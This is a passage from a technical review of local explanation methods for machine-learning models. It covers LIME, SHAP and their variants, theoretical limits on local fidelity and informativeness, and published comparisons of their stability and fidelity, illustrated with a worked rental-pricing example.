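Several methods choose the neighbourhood differently. MAPLE (2018) trains a random forest and gives the most weight to training cases that often fall in the same leaves as x. Laugel and colleagues (2018) proposed centring the samples on the nearest point where the label changes instead of on x, because a classifier's output may be flat at x and the features that matter for the label are easier to see at the boundary. LEAFAGE similarly builds its linear formula from training cases close to x on both sides of the boundary. s-LIME (2022) addresses the vanishing weights by making the alterations smaller when the user asks for a more local explanation, whereas LIME only reduces their influence.

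These choices affect what the formula explains as well as how accurate it is. A formula fitted at the boundary shows what would separate the two labels, but may be wrong about the effect of small changes at x. A formula fitted to real cases avoids impossible bookings, but when two features always change together, it can't show which one the model uses.

### No formula fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues express the dependence on the neighbourhood as a "no free lunch" theorem. Let G be the class of permitted explanations, such as all linear formulas. For each formula in G, take its largest error over all inputs, and let d be the smallest of these worst-case errors, which measures how far f is from G. According to the theorem, if a formula in G does well in one neighbourhood of x, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d.

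The proof is short:

1. Take the explanation g and find the input where its error is largest.
2. Draw a straight line from x to that input, and let the new neighbourhood consist of the inputs on this line.
3. The largest error in this neighbourhood is g's worst error anywhere. This is at least d, because no formula in G has a smaller worst-case error than d.

We can test this on the rental program with up to 10 days and 5 extras. The linear formula with the smallest worst-case error has the same slopes as the program at 5 days and 2.5 extras. It is off by 12.5 at each of the four corners of this range, so d is 12.5. The customer's formula has its largest error at 10 days and 5 extras, where it is off by 24. This is above 12.5, as the theorem requires.

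The curvature bound limits where such errors can occur. For an error of 12.5, a booking must be at least 5 away from the customer's. Halfway along the line from her booking to the worst one, the error is 6, and a tenth of the way along, it is 0.24. The theorem does not rule out a good fit near x, because its new neighbourhood can extend as far as necessary to include a bad input. It also concerns the largest error rather than the average, so a single rare input is enough. If f is linear, d is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any error.

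The result implies less than its name suggests. Han and colleagues correctly conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. The same is true of claims that one method is more faithful than another.

### Two tests with opposite winners

Han and colleagues also ran an experiment to illustrate the theorem. They explained a neural network's predictions for 100 randomly chosen test cases from the life-expectancy data, using seven of the eight methods in their framework. For each explanation, they changed the lowest-scoring features and measured how much the prediction moved. If the explanation is good, the prediction should move little, since these features are supposed to be unimportant. In one version, they replaced the features with zero, and in the other they added normally distributed noise.

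Han and colleagues found that the five methods that return contributions, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients, which return slopes, did best when noise was added. They report consistent results for other models, for the credit data, and when they changed the highest-scoring features instead.

The rental example shows why. The table gives the average size of the change in price when we alter one feature of the customer's booking:

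| Alteration | Days | Extras |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 8 | 4 |
| Add noise with σ = 1 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

An explanation built from contributions ranks the extras lowest, which is correct for the test with zeros, while one built from slopes ranks the days lowest, which is correct for the test with noise. Neither explanation is wrong, but each does better on the alterations it was designed for.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about tests than about the theorem, because it compares rankings and does not measure the worst error of any formula. It shows that the way a benchmark alters features can decide the winner in advance. Setting a feature to zero is not neutral either. Han and colleagues had rescaled the features to run from 0 to 1, so zero was the lowest value in the data, which is an extreme case for infant mortality or national income.

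### When an explanation is informative

Measuring fidelity requires access to f, which the recipient of an explanation often lacks. A loan applicant, for example, may see only the decision and a list of weights. Günther and colleagues ask what such a person can learn from the explanation beyond the prediction itself.

Their definition starts from a class of functions that the recipient considers possible, for example all linear functions or all decision trees of depth three. The prediction f(x) rules out the functions that give a different output at x. The explanation then rules out those that would have received a different explanation. An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function, and informative only if the remaining class is also less complex.

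Günther and colleagues measure the complexity of a class of functions by its Rademacher complexity, a standard tool in learning theory. To compute it, one picks inputs at random, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds the function in the class whose outputs best match the labels. The average quality of this match is the complexity of the class. A class that can match any labels has the highest possible complexity, and knowing that f belongs to it does not help predict f on new inputs.

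Suppose the customer knows that the price is a linear function and that her own booking costs 8. Many linear functions fit these facts, but only one has slopes of 2 and 4, so the slopes are highly informative. But if she knows only that the price is a differentiable function, she can infer nothing about the prices of other bookings from the slopes. A function can have slopes of 2 and 4 at her booking and still bend sharply enough to give the other bookings any prices at all.

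The table summarizes the main results. An anchor is a rule such as "at least 4 days and at least 1 extra", together with the share of inputs satisfying the rule that have the same label as x.

| Explanation | Informative if f is known to be | Not informative if f can be |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes at x | linear, or smooth with limits on the slopes and on how fast they change | any differentiable function, or any polynomial |
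| SHAP with the marginal average | a decision tree of limited depth | a decision tree of any depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of limited depth | a decision tree of any depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | |
| Some input with a different label | a decision tree of limited depth | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function |
| The nearest input with a different label | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | |

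The result on SHAP is less obvious than the one on slopes, since SHAP uses outputs from all over the input space. But with the marginal average, the SHAP values at x depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. For the rental, these inputs are the bookings with exactly 4 days or exactly 1 extra. A deep enough tree can give any outputs on a finite set of other bookings, by putting them in tiny regions that exclude these inputs, and still have the average output that the SHAP values require.

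The same holds when f is a sum of deep trees that each use one feature. SHAP then recovers each feature's own term minus that term's average. This is usually considered SHAP's best case, but we can't infer a term's value at other points from its value at x.

The two explanations that are informative even for deep trees both describe a region. An anchor without exceptions guarantees the label throughout its range, and the nearest input with a different label guarantees that everything closer has the same label as x. Günther and colleagues add that practical software finds a nearby input with a different label but not necessarily the nearest one, so closer inputs may also have a different label from x.

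Günther and colleagues' results on slopes do not automatically apply to every linear proxy model. One class they study contains functions that stay within a small distance ε of a linear function but may have tiny, steep ripples. The slope at a single point is uninformative for these functions, because it may belong to a ripple. But a line fitted to noisy copies of x, as in C-LIME, averages over the ripples. If the noise has standard deviation σ, each weight differs from the underlying slope by at most ε/σ. With ripples of 0.01 and a standard deviation of one day, the customer's estimate of the price per day would be off by at most 0.01. Günther and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to averaged slopes when the averaging covers only a small neighbourhood. In this example, that would mean noise so small that ε/σ is large, and the weights could then be far from the underlying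 slopes.

The definition also gives only a yes-or-no answer. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that slopes are very informative for linear functions, less informative as the permitted curvature rises, and uninformative when curvature is unlimited. They do not know how much curvature still allows useful explanations. They cite work showing that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature, so a trained network may be far from the worst case. But the results establish that the recipient can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is.

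One objection is that a local explanation is meant to account for the decision f(x), not to reveal the rest of f. Günther and colleagues reply that we can hardly judge an explanation method by looking at each explanation in isolation, and that all the common methods query f on other inputs anyway. This reply is strongest when people use an explanation to check a model for discrimination or to decide what to change. It is weaker for a customer who asks only how her price compares with a typical one.

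### Adding a guarantee

Günther and colleagues suggest two remedies. The developer can disclose that the model is simple or smooth, or can attach a guarantee to the explanation. In a locally stable explanation, the developer states a radius r and a number δ along with the weights, and guarantees that within distance r of x, the explanations for any two inputs differ by at most δ times the distance between the inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that slopes with this guarantee are informative for all differentiable functions with bounded slopes, while slopes without it are not.

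For the rental program, the firm could tell the customer that the slopes are 2 per day and 4 per extra, with r = 3 and δ = 1. She can then put δ in place of M in the curvature bound. For 5 days and 2 extras, the formula gives 14 and the squared distance is 2, so the price must be between 13 and 15. Without the guarantee, she would not know how far to trust the estimate of 14. The actual price is 15.

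A customer has to take the developer's word for the guarantee. She may find a violation by querying the program, but she can't confirm that there are none between the bookings she has tried. Günther and colleagues cite earlier work by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showing that auditing explanations after the fact is hard.

Günther and colleagues cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as an example of legislation that establishes a right to an explanation, though they note that its interpretation is still debated. They argue that nothing tangible follows from the usual explanations unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable, and that legislators surely had something else in mind. They therefore find it "hard to imagine" that current local methods could be appropriate under the Act. They leave to future work whether explanations with added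 guarantees would be suitable, or whether auditors and regulators should abandon the approach.

This mathematical argument shows that the weights alone do not let the recipient verify or contest much about the model. It bears only indirectly on the law. Courts and regulators must decide whether Article 86 requires an explanation that lets the recipient do so, or only an understandable account of one decision.

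### Surrogates that are not linear

If a linear formula fits badly, we can use a more flexible one. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) keeps LIME's general procedure but replaces the linear formula with a small neural network. The method fits an ordinary decision tree to the model's outputs on the altered inputs, converts the tree into a network that has smooth transitions where the tree had sharp splits, and then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted squared error.

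The paper compares this method with a linear formula and an ordinary tree on eight tabular datasets, using a neural network with four hidden layers as the black box. The table shows the average R² on altered inputs.

| Dataset | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
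| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural decision tree had the highest fidelity on seven datasets, and the linear formula had the highest on Ames Housing. The gap was largest on California Housing, where the linear formula accounted for only 30% of the variation in the black box's outputs. Readers could not have learned this from the weights alone.

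A low R² can mean that the neighbourhood is too wide for any linear formula, even when the slopes at x are right. The rental formula, whose slopes are exactly right, would also score 0.297 if σ were about 6.9. A flexible surrogate can score higher by fitting the peculiarities of its own samples, so fresh altered inputs are especially important in this comparison. The neural trees' explanations also varied more between runs on some datasets. On Digits, their average similarity was 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the linear formula.

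A richer surrogate can also have high fidelity even when its slopes predict the model poorly. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos can extract rules from the tree, but they also define the explanation as the list of the surrogate's slopes at x, one per feature. The R² of 0.960 measures the fit of the whole tree, not of that list. If a surrogate reproduced the rental program perfectly, its R² would be 1, but its slopes at the booking would still be 2 and 4, and a customer who used them to predict other prices would make the same errors as before.

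To pass on the extra fidelity, the explanation has to show the extra terms. With a baseline of zeros, the formula

4·(days present) + 4·(days and extra both present)

gives the right price for all four on/off bookings. The same applies to the earlier example of two sentences that state the same fact. The linear formula, with a constant of 1 and a weight of 2 for each sentence, is wrong by 1 for every combination and has an R² of 0.67. A formula with 4 for each sentence and −4 for both together is exact, and the negative term reveals that the sentences are redundant.

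The obstacle is the number of possible terms. A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, and far more groups of three or more. Two methods from 2025, SPEX and ProxySPEX, make the search feasible for language models by assuming that only a few interactions matter. SPEX finds them with techniques from signal processing and error-correcting codes, which can identify a few large terms among a huge number of candidates without testing each one. When a large group of features interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. ProxySPEX uses this regularity as well. It fits decision trees to the language model's outputs on shortened inputs and extracts the important interactions from the trees, which takes fewer queries than SPEX.

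Interaction terms make the explanation longer and change what a single weight means. In the formula for the rental, the extra has no weight of its own, although removing it would halve the price. A customer who looked only for the bar labelled "extras" would conclude that the extra cost her nothing.

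## LIME and SHAP measured side by side

Several research groups have scored LIME and SHAP explanations of the same predictions. SHAP's weights usually change less from one run to the next, while LIME usually fits the model better on the altered inputs that LIME generates. Both findings have exceptions, which depend on the number of features, the number of times each method queries the model, and how the score is defined.

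### Four scores for one explanation

*To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore et al., 2021) introduced LEAF, a software framework that scores local linear explanations. The user chooses K, the number of features an explanation may show, and LEAF calculates four scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it compares | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Local concordance | f and g at x | 1 minus the difference between f(x) and g(x) |
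| Local fidelity | The labels f and g give to LIME's altered inputs | F1 score, which is 1 if all the labels agree |
| Reiteration similarity | The features shown in repeated explanations of x | Features in both explanations divided by features in either, averaged over all pairs |
| Prescriptivity | f and g at the nearest input where g reaches the boundary between two labels | 1 minus twice the difference, for a boundary at 0.5 |

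Prescriptivity measures whether a person could use the explanation to change the outcome. Suppose our rental customer wants to pay 6 instead of 8. According to the linear proxy model, the smallest change that achieves this is to rent for 3.8 days with 0.6 extras, for which the program charges 6.08. If she used the slopes of 1.5 and 2 converted from contributions, she would choose 3.52 days and 0.36 extras and pay 4.79, missing her target by 1.21 instead of 0.08.

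Reiteration similarity is harder to interpret because its scale depends on K. With K = 4, two explanations that share three features score 3/5, or 0.6. With K = 8 and only ten features to choose from, any two explanations share at least six features, so even random choices score at least 0.6.

### One prediction explained fifty times

Amparore and colleagues illustrated LEAF with a random forest that uses ten personality traits to predict whether someone often consumes caffeine. For one person, the forest's output f(x) was 0.72. They ran each method 50 times with K = 4, using 5,000 altered inputs for LIME and up to 5,000 sets of features for SHAP.

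| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Local concordance | 0.78 | 0.949 |
| Local fidelity | 0.762 | 0.375 |

SHAP's full formula matches f(x) exactly, but with only four features it gave 0.67 instead of 0.72. LIME's output was further off, by 0.22 on average. SHAP showed the same four features every time, while LIME's selection varied, and the two methods' top four features differed. SHAP also had higher prescriptivity.

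LIME's higher local fidelity is weak evidence that it explained this prediction better. LEAF tests both formulas on the kind of altered inputs LIME uses to fit its own formula, and Amparore and colleagues acknowledge that this favours LIME. SHAP does not fit its formula to those inputs. LEAF also has to convert SHAP's contributions into slopes before testing them, and the conversion can add errors. A test that used Kernel SHAP's on/off inputs, weighted by the Shapley kernel, would have favoured SHAP.

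### Results on four datasets

The main experiment used four datasets, on drug consumption (10 features), heart risk (15), breast cancer (30) and heart arrhythmia (279). Amparore and colleagues trained six classifiers on each dataset: a linear model, logistic regression, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour model, a small neural network and a support vector machine. They then explained 100 predictions 50 times each.

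On the drug data, SHAP gave the same explanation every time, while LIME was highly repeatable only for the linear and logistic models and for larger K. On the other three datasets, SHAP's explanations varied too. SHAP was slightly more repeatable than LIME on average, but with both methods the selected features changed a great deal for some inputs. Amparore and colleagues concluded that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME and that its advantage is limited to datasets with few features.

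The neural network and the support vector machine were the hardest to explain. On the drug data, LIME and SHAP both had low fidelity and low prescriptivity for these two models. Part of the difficulty may come from the models themselves. The support vector machine classified only 50% of the arrhythmia test cases correctly, so its output may have hardly varied from one input to another. With so little variation to explain, the ranking of features would depend on noise.

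Amparore and colleagues chose the following example because its prescriptivity was high. A neural network gave a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart risk of 0.81. Changing three features in line with a SHAP explanation, including lowering her systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, reduced the predicted risk to about 0.49. The example shows only how the model responds, not whether treatment would help the patient.

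### REVEL's corrections

Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, criticized all four of LEAF's scores. Local concordance can reach its worst value before f and g disagree as much as possible. The fidelity score counts outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 as a complete disagreement because they fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Reiteration similarity ignores the weights, so it doesn't detect when a feature counts for the prediction in one run and against it in the next. Prescriptivity assumes that features can change by any amount, which is impossible for a word or a patch of an image.

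REVEL keeps LEAF's names for most of the scores but changes the calculations. Concordance and fidelity compare the probabilities of all classes instead of a single label. Repeatability is the cosine similarity between two sets of weights, which is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and −1 if the proportions match but every sign is reversed. For prescriptivity, REVEL removes the most important features until g changes its label, then compares f and g on the resulting input.

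Sevillano-García and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on an image classifier, using four datasets of small images. They divided each image into 64 square patches and allowed 800 queries per explanation. SHAP was more repeatable. LIME had better fidelity unless its kernel was wide, and it better predicted what would happen when enough patches were removed to change the label. The team preferred LIME overall for these tasks.

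They suspect that SHAP was so repeatable because it kept using nearly the same images, all close to the original. If so, the narrow sampling that made SHAP repeatable also made it less accurate for images further from the original. They also wrote their own sampling procedures for both methods, so the results may not apply to the standard packages.

### Why repeated runs differ

LIME draws new altered inputs for each run, so its weights vary around the values they would have with unlimited samples. For the rental program, we can calculate the standard deviation across runs of the weight on days. The table gives it for the noisy bookings around 4 days and 1 extra (with noise of one day and one extra) and for the four bins per feature used earlier.

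| Altered bookings per run | Noisy bookings, average weight 2 | Bins, average weight −11 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

For the bins, the calculation counts all samples equally and gives each one its bin's average values. The spread shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the spread takes four times as many queries. The bins produce more noise because their samples include bookings that cost as much as 70, and the linear formula misses much of that variation. With 50 samples, the days and the extras would swap ranks in roughly one run in seven.

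Kernel SHAP has no such noise for the rental program, because it can query all four combinations of two features. According to Amparore and colleagues, the SHAP package by default queries at most 2F + 2,048 combinations for F features. This covers all 2,048 combinations of 11 features, but not all 4,096 combinations of 12. With 12 or more features, the package queries a random selection, and the contributions vary between runs.

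The background values can add further variation. The firm with linear prices charges 2 per day. Suppose each run draws 40 of its past rentals at random, and rental lengths have a standard deviation of one day. The contribution of days would then vary by about 0.3 between runs. A test that reuses the same 40 rentals will not detect this variation.

More samples do not help if the neighbourhood is unsuitable. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) created data with eight features and used a decision tree on the first three to divide the inputs into six regions. The label in each region was supposed to depend on a different set of three features. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one input from each region.

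In three of the regions, LIME mostly selected the features that divided the regions instead of those that mattered locally. When Zhang and colleagues sampled from a range ten times narrower around one of these inputs, LIME found the three local features. However, they judged LIME against the rules that generated the data, which the forest may not have learned exactly. The labelling rule as printed also gives every input the same label if the remaining coefficients are zero, so the paper's description of it must be incomplete.

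Zhang and colleagues also found that repeatability varies between inputs. For one message to an online newsgroup about cryptography, LIME selected the same relevant words in every run, including "crypto". For another message, using the same classifier, it selected uninformative words. Repeatability on one prediction is therefore weak evidence of repeatability on the same model's other predictions.

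### Making the weights steadier

The simplest remedy is to keep sampling until the weights settle. S-LIME uses the central limit theorem, which describes how averages vary between samples, to estimate how many altered inputs this takes. To reduce the spread of the binned weight on days from 0.35 to 0.1, for example, LIME would need about 62,000 altered bookings instead of 5,000.

BayLIME can also stabilize the weights by using prior knowledge. If the prior counts as much as the samples, it halves the spread of the weights, but it also moves each weight halfway to its prior value. With a prior value of zero, the weight on days would be about −5.5 instead of −11. The explanation would be more repeatable but no more accurate, so BayLIME is useful only if the prior is well founded.

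Another approach is to waste fewer samples. LIME often draws altered inputs from a wide area and then gives most of them little weight. If we draw bookings with a standard deviation of 5 and weight them with a kernel that reduces it to 1, 5,000 samples are only as useful as about 390 drawn with a standard deviation of 1 from the start. With ten features instead of two, they would be less useful than a single such sample. GLIME reduces this waste by drawing samples closer to x.

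Better sampling also reduces the noise in estimated Shapley values. In the rental example with a baseline of zeros, a random order attributes either 4 or 8 to the days, and the average over 100 random orders has a standard deviation of 0.2. If we use each order together with its reverse, the average is always exactly 6. This works for any model in which features interact only in pairs, but some noise remains when three or more interact.

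Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues compared several of these methods with their own, SMILE, on a formula with five variables (*Explaining Black Boxes with a SMILE*, 2023). SMILE compares groups of samples instead of single points. Over 20 runs, the features selected by LIME and S-LIME varied somewhat, while those selected by SMILE, BayLIME and SHAP were stable.

The test is limited because it covers only one input. With five features, SHAP has only 32 combinations to query, so it doesn't need to sample. Two variables also have the same coefficient in the formula, so if an explanation can include only one of them, the selection can change from run to run even when the weights hardly change.

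### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement, they meant that the methods gave different top features, or gave the top features a different order or different signs. Twenty-four thought the sizes of the weights could not be compared between methods.

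Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on two tabular datasets, a collection of news articles and a set of images. Their feature agreement score is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Their rank agreement score is stricter and counts only shared features in the same position. For the rental with k = 2, an explanation built from slopes and one built from contributions have a feature agreement of 1, since both include the days and the extras, but a rank agreement of 0 because the order is reversed.

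The methods disagreed more on text than on tabular data. In most comparisons of the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1. The methods also disagreed more on the credit data, which has 20 features, than on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, which has seven. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since a longer list of features gives the methods more ways to disagree.

Sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the explanations settled or used far more than earlier work had recommended. At least some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. On the tabular data, vanilla gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair returns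 slopes and the second returns contributions, so we would expect the pairs to disagree even if every method worked perfectly.

On images, where LIME and Kernel SHAP both explained a classifier by switching the same patches on and off, their rank correlation was 0.90 and they shared 95% of their top features. The two methods still used different kernels, but they measured much more similar things than on tables, where LIME can return slopes. The gradient methods, which score single pixels instead of patches, disagreed strongly. For example, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was only 0.001.

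Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations of the same prediction to 25 researchers and practitioners (24 according to the paper's introduction) to find out how they deal with disagreement. In 68% of the responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In 86%, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. But the participants had no particular decision to make, and without one there may be no right choice between a slope and a contribution.

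LIME and SHAP can disagree because of estimation error or because they answer different questions. To tell these apart, we can first run each method several times on the same input. If two runs of LIME differ as much as LIME and SHAP do, the disagreement may be noise. If each method gives consistent results, we can give both the same altered inputs and background values. Any disagreement this removes came from the methods answering different questions. If the model has few features, we can also calculate the exact Shapley values and measure SHAP's error directly.

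The widest comparison, *A comparative study of additive local explanation methods based on feature influences*, covers 304 datasets from OpenML, a public collection. In it, LIME and SHAP handled large numbers of features efficiently and produced understandable global explanations, but their local explanations lacked precision. Methods that calculate the effects of groups of features gave better local explanations but took too much computation when there were many features. The choice of method therefore depends partly on the number of features, as it did in the LEAF experiments. The journal version, *A quantitative approach for the comparison of additive local explanation methods* (2023), used six measures.

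### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly confirm that SHAP is more repeatable than LIME. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP was generally the most stable of four methods, followed by LIME. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), LIME also scored lower than SHAP, and its scores depended on the model. On a German credit dataset, they ranged from 0.791 for a random forest down to 0.636 for LightGBM, another tree-based model.

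*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) has the most careful design of the recent studies. Patel first measured how much each method's explanations varied between runs, using a random forest trained to predict income from 12 features and explaining 120 predictions several times. Age's share of the total weight varied about five times as much between runs of LIME as between runs of Kernel SHAP. The rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for SHAP.

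But Kernel SHAP had a larger budget, as Patel states. It evaluated 1,500 sets of features with 40 background cases each, or 60,000 inputs, while LIME evaluated 5,000. If LIME's noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, as in the rental example, twelve times as many samples would reduce it by a factor of about 3.5. LIME would then be only about 1.5 times as noisy as SHAP, rather than five times.

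Patel's main experiment replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range before passing it to the model. SHAP's weight on age changed by more than its usual noise in all six versions of the test, and LIME's in only two. Patel proves that, for Kernel SHAP, rounding the ages is the same as explaining the original model for a person of a different age, with different background values. The contributions should therefore change, so this result doesn't mean SHAP made more errors. Rounding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of the people, and the top three features typically stayed the same.

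*ProfileXAI* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for stability. It found SHAP more faithful to the model but less robust, and LIME the best balance of the two. The study measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, not how much it changes when the method is repeated on the same input. Adding a second extra to the rental changes the exact slopes of the price from 2 and 4 to 3 and 4, a distance of 1, and the exact contributions from 6 and 2 to 8 and 4, a distance of 2.8. SHAP would therefore look less robust in this example even if both methods were free of error.

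In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), LIME and SHAP both scored as unstable on a neural network, with much lower stability than DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT needs no random samples, which may explain part of its advantage.

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, combine robustness and fidelity into a single "Trust Score". They tested the score on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar, using 253 records with 83 features and explaining 30 test cases. The table shows how stable the explanations were when noise was added to the input, where 1 means no change.

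| Model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.902 | 0.700 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.978 | 0.658 |
| Neural network | 0.694 | 0.738 |

The comparison used TreeSHAP for the two tree-based models, which calculates contributions from the structure of the trees without sampling. The neural network required Kernel SHAP, and there SHAP's advantage disappeared. This fits the LEAF result from 2021, although 30 cases from one small dataset are not much evidence.

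The fidelity half of the Trust Score has a more serious problem. To calculate it, Ralinirina and colleagues replace the most important features with their averages and use

fidelity = 1 − (change in the prediction) / (original prediction)

The score is therefore close to 1 when removing the "important" features barely changes the prediction, which is a sign of a bad explanation. The paper instead interprets a high score as a sign of a good one. On the neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by less than 2%, but the paper cites the score of 0.984 as evidence that these features matter. Removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%, yet LIME gets the higher Trust Score for this model, 0.812 compared with 0.729.

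The same error affects the paper's conclusion about XGBoost. Fidelity was about 0.62 whether Ralinirina and colleagues removed 3 features or 82, which they took as a sign that the measure had stopped working. A simpler explanation, given the formula, is that the top three features account for almost all of the change in the prediction, and that both LIME and SHAP found them.

Fidelity scores can also be high by construction. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, report a SHAP fidelity of 1.00 for a neural network that detects faults in power systems. Their score measures whether the constant and the contributions add up to the prediction, which Kernel SHAP guarantees by design. They score LIME on its fit to altered inputs instead, so the two methods' scores are not comparable. Patel also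 found that SHAP's sum matched the prediction exactly, but treated this as a check on the software, not as evidence of quality.

Stability has a similar limitation, because a method can return the same poor explanation every time. In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's comparison, LIME with a linear formula often had stability scores close to 1, even on datasets where it fitted the model poorly. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that LIME's errors were larger and more variable than those of two newer variants, one of which the paper proposes. In that paper, "stability" partly means that errors are similar across inputs, so a method could meet that standard while giving a different explanation on each run.

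None of these scores shows that a model is fair, since the party that supplies a model can make such explanations look harmless.

The LEAF findings from 2021 have held up fairly well. SHAP is exactly repeatable when it can query every combination of features or use the structure of a tree, and LIME is usually noisier at its default settings. The claim that SHAP loses its advantage with many features is less certain. It fits the results for the Madagascar neural network but not those for the REVEL images, where SHAP was steadier than LIME with 64 patches. The size of SHAP's advantage is also uncertain, because SHAP had twelve times as many model queries as LIME in Patel's study.
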